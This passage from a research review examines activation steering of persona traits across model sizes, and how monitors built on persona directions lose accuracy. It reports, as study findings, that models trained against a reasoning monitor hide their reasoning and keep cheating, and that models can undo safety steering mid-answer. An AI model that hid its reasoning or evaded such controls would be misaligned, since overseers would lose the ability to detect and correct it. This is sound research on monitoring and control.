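A monitor that reads only $b_1$ then measures $1/\sqrt m$ of the shift. The table also gives the monitor's error rate, assuming normally distributed projections with a standard deviation of 1, $s=4$, and a threshold halfway between ordinary and persona answers.

| Directions $m$ | Share of the length along $b_1$ | Answers the monitor misjudges | Share of the length left after removing $b_1$ |
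|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.87 |
| 19 | 0.23 | 32% | 0.97 |

The values 4 and 19 are the component counts for roles in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They make the example pessimistic because the leading components hold more than an equal share of the variance, and because the counts describe hundreds of roles while $\Delta$ is the shift for a single role.

Extracting the direction again in the larger model can avoid the loss. The difference of means would then be $\Delta$, and a monitor along it would measure the full length of $\Delta$, however many directions $\Delta$ combines. The loss returns if the persona shifts activations differently in real conversations than in the extraction prompts. Something like this already happens at 7 billion parameters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found cosine similarities of about 0.45 between vectors for evil from different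 text formats, so a monitor built from one format would measure less than half of the average shift in another. A monitor along a single direction would lose about as much if $\Delta$ were spread evenly over five.

### Mapping a direction into a larger model

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested whether a direction from a small model can steer a larger one from the same family. They ran the same text through Gemma 2 2B and 9B and fitted an affine map from the small model's activations $h^S$ to the large model's $h^T$:

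$$\min_{A,p}\ \mathbb E\,\big\lVert A\,h^S+p-h^T\big\rVert_2$$

They then extracted a refusal direction in the 2B model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, mapped it, and added it to the 9B model. The mapped direction affected refusals about as much as one extracted in the 9B model, based on 15 samples per steering strength. Steering with mapped and native vectors also gave highly correlated scores on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested.

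This is good evidence that the direction carries over, but not that the layer does, because Bello and colleagues searched for a layer that worked in each model before fitting the map for refusal. The map could also miss some of the larger model's refusal directions. The 2B model has 2,304 coordinates and the 9B model has 3,584, so the mapped vectors can span at most 2,304 dimensions. If the 9B model also expressed refusal along a direction outside that space, steering with a mapped vector could still succeed but would not reveal that direction.

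The published formula adds the offset $p$ to the mapped steering vector, which is odd because $p$ cancels in the difference between two activations. If the code does the same, every mapped vector contains a component unrelated to the behaviour.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) transferred a direction across a much larger size gap, from Qwen3-1.7B to a 235B model. The direction makes a reasoning model double-check its work less often, a reasoning habit that is only loosely comparable to a character trait. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. At 35 points in one maths solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to predict an ordinary next step, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the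 differences between them. The table shows the results on 400 maths questions, with steering strength given as a multiple of the residual stream's length.

| Qwen3 model | Layer | Relative depth | Strength | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 |
| 30B | 34 of 48 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 |
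| 235B | 67 of 94 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 |

Mapped directions shortened answers at every model size. The map alone doesn't explain this, since random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer. Mapping may weaken a direction's effect. A difference-of-means direction for the same behaviour reduced token use by 26.7% when Vitenko built it in the 8B model and by 22.0% when it was mapped from the 1.7B model.

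Vitenko kept the relative depth fixed but had to tune the strength separately for each model, and the strengths follow no obvious trend with size. On harder competition problems, raising the 235B model's strength from 1.5 to 2 caused 39% of its attempts to hit the token limit. Results were less sensitive to the choice of layer. In the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, while layer 18 was too weak. That range includes both the layer at the same relative depth (26) and the one at the same distance from the output (28), so the sweep can't distinguish between those two rules.

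Reading the larger models worked less well. Vitenko mapped their activations into the 1.7B model's space and used that model's autoencoder to describe and rebuild them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the score was 0.63 for the 1.7B model's own activations, 0.33 for the 8B model's and 0.39 for the 30B model's. A harder test used points where the small and the large model read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions mostly covered the text and barely reflected that difference, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. A monitor carried over in this way could therefore miss what is specific to the larger model, which is what it would be needed for.

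### Retuning the layer and the strength

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, argue against fixed steering settings using results from 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. A concept such as Paris passed their test if its direction made the model favour Paris over a control such as Tokyo, the control's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. They first steered five Qwen3 models at two thirds of the depth, using a steering vector as long as the residual stream vector. They then steered each model at the layer and strength that had worked best on other concepts.

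| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative depth and strength for all | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The two rows come from somewhat different pipelines, so the gap within each column is only approximate. But the first row alone would suggest that steering works worse in larger models, while the second shows no such decline. The selected layer was at about 0.8 of the depth in every model. The relative-depth rule would therefore have worked here, and the guess of two thirds was wrong for all of them. These concepts are single words, which respond to steering at later layers than character traits do, so this result does not support using 0.8 for personas.

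Wu and colleagues also found a misleading trend in the opposite direction. When they added the difference of means without rescaling it and measured only the probability of the target word, the effect grew steadily with model size. The unscaled vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's length, with no consistent relation to model size. After they rescaled the vectors and chose layers on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though the interval is still consistent with a moderate increase. Steering also had a clear effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

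This weakens the finding of Ali and colleagues that larger Llama 2 models are harder to steer, because they didn't scale their vectors to the residual stream. But larger models may still be harder to steer. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 16 combinations of data set and steering method, using a score that combined success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger in two. That score is more relevant than a change in one word's probability for someone who wants usable text from a steered model.

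The extraction recipe can also fail. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested it on 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They could amplify 16 of the traits in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss, which already showed 7 others by default. For evil, gpt-oss refused to write the examples that the recipe needs. A vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss did bring out evil in the original, so the direction existed even though the recipe couldn't find it. The two models come from different developers, and Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size.

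### Recovering from steering mid-answer

A larger model may also undo some of the steering while it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports an experiment in which five models answered everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while being steered towards an unrelated topic. For each topic, the researchers set the steering strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt separately.

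In one answer, with steering on throughout, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0, but still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Layers after the steered one | Answers that restarted and improved |
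|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 13 | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 0.48 | 24 | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 0.62 | 16 | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 0.62 | 10 | below 1% |

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of the restarts improved the score. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers from the models contained a restart.

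The model doesn't seem to need special access to its own activations to notice that an answer is off topic, since reading the text is enough to trigger a restart. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer to continue, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Steering mainly hindered correction. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and half of those restarts succeeded.

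It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. On a separate relevance score, steered text with nothing before it averaged 8.7, text that followed an unsteered, on-topic passage of matched length averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart averaged 54.5. About half of the improvement comes from having relevant text to continue. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from later layers that counteract the steering. The researchers also found 26 sparse autoencoder features that play some part in restarts. Switching them off lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features didn't lower it.

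It is doubtful that this is an effect of size, partly because of the choice of layer. The researchers planned to steer the 70B model at layer 50 but moved to layer 33 after seeing better results there. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias, but say they fixed the layer before their main experiments on switching features off. They also suspect that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. If so, the 70B model had an advantage in the comparison, because 47 layers followed the steered one, compared with at most 24 in the other models.

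The advantage probably doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers tried two layers on Gemma 2 27B and kept the one with more recoveries, but the rate was still below 1%. The result also doesn't depend on using features from layer 50 at layer 33, because vectors they extracted at layer 33 from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%. A clean test would steer the 8B model at about 40% of its depth and the 70B model at 60%, with the same procedure for setting strength.

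Spontaneous recovery of this kind seems to weaken persona steering only slightly. The researchers deliberately left out abstract features, including most that concern conversational style, because models struggle to notice that such steering is abnormal. Steering towards warmth or sarcasm is closer to those features than to the ones they tested. However, the judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back to its usual manner without announcing it. Prompting the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic increased successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%, and a similar instruction might weaken steering that a developer had added for safety.

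### A thousand dimensions

In Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure*, Africa and Irving (2026) start from the fact that nobody can specify the trillions of parameters of a modern model one by one, but behaviours seem to come in coupled groups. Examples include emergent misalignment and the finding that a model trained on another model's unrelated output can pick up that model's preferences. Africa and Irving trace this coupling to the training text, in which knowing one thing about a writer helps to predict many others. For instance, a person who writes malicious code may be malicious in other ways.

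Africa and Irving hope for a "1000-or-so-dimensional structure" that describes how behaviours are coupled. They don't believe that one dimension from good to evil captures all of the coupling. If it did, developers would only have to set that dimension correctly. With the larger structure, developers could spend far more care on each example that matters for alignment, and might find a point in the space from which further training leads to a well-behaved system.

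Africa and Irving's own objection is that if developers push bad behaviour out of the thousand dimensions they measure, it may reappear in another thousand that they don't. Their examples come from training. When developers train a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model learns to hide the reasoning and continues to cheat. Controlling the persona should be enough if the persona accounts for everything the model does on purpose, but if something else in the model also pursues goals, that part could get around the control.

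Experiments on activations offer some support for both the hope and the objection. Capping activations along a single axis prevented more than half of the harmful answers, a large effect for one dimension out of several thousand, but the rest remained. Removing a direction taken from one misaligned Olmo model made another more harmful. This shows that such edits can have side effects, but it isn't evidence of hiding, because the model didn't learn anything in response to the edit. Testing the objection would require training a model against a set of persona directions and then searching for the same behaviour along others.

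Nobody has measured whether the persona space has a thousand dimensions. The counts of 4 to 19 components for roles came from a few hundred vectors, which couldn't have spanned that many. In the worst case, where a shift is spread evenly over a thousand directions, a monitor along one of them would capture about 3% of the shift's magnitude. Africa and Irving also expect the structure to change. They argue that the space a model has after pretraining reflects human behaviour at human ability, so a system that far exceeds people can't have the same one.

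In the comments on the post, one reader worried that a personality vector might be low-dimensional in a small model but not in a larger one, and asked for a scaling law for personas. Another replied that clean, interpretable structure seems to appear more clearly in larger models, and that several recent tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave much nicer results on Claude than on Qwen 27B or Llama 70B. The first reader's worry turned out to come from how often small-model results fail to generalise, not from anything specific to personas.

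The best evidence that larger models may represent personas in more dimensions is that Llama 3.3 70B needed the most components for roles, and that larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones for truth and refusal. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size on character traits.

Billa predicted more steerable concepts in larger Pythia models, but the largest of them has only 6.9 billion parameters, about the size at which most persona research begins. The transfer experiments add a little evidence, since a direction that still works after a linear map into a 235B model must still exist at that scale, but they don't measure how many other directions the larger model has. Vitenko's natural language autoencoder for a 1.7B model had a reconstruction score of 0.63, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that the tool's developers report for their own models, so large models have at most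 a small advantage on this measure.

Both readers could be right. A larger model might represent each trait more cleanly and still use more dimensions for character as a whole, because it distinguishes more kinds of people. A single trait's direction would then carry over well, but a monitor that tracked only the small model's few main axes would miss a growing share of the possible characters as model size increased.
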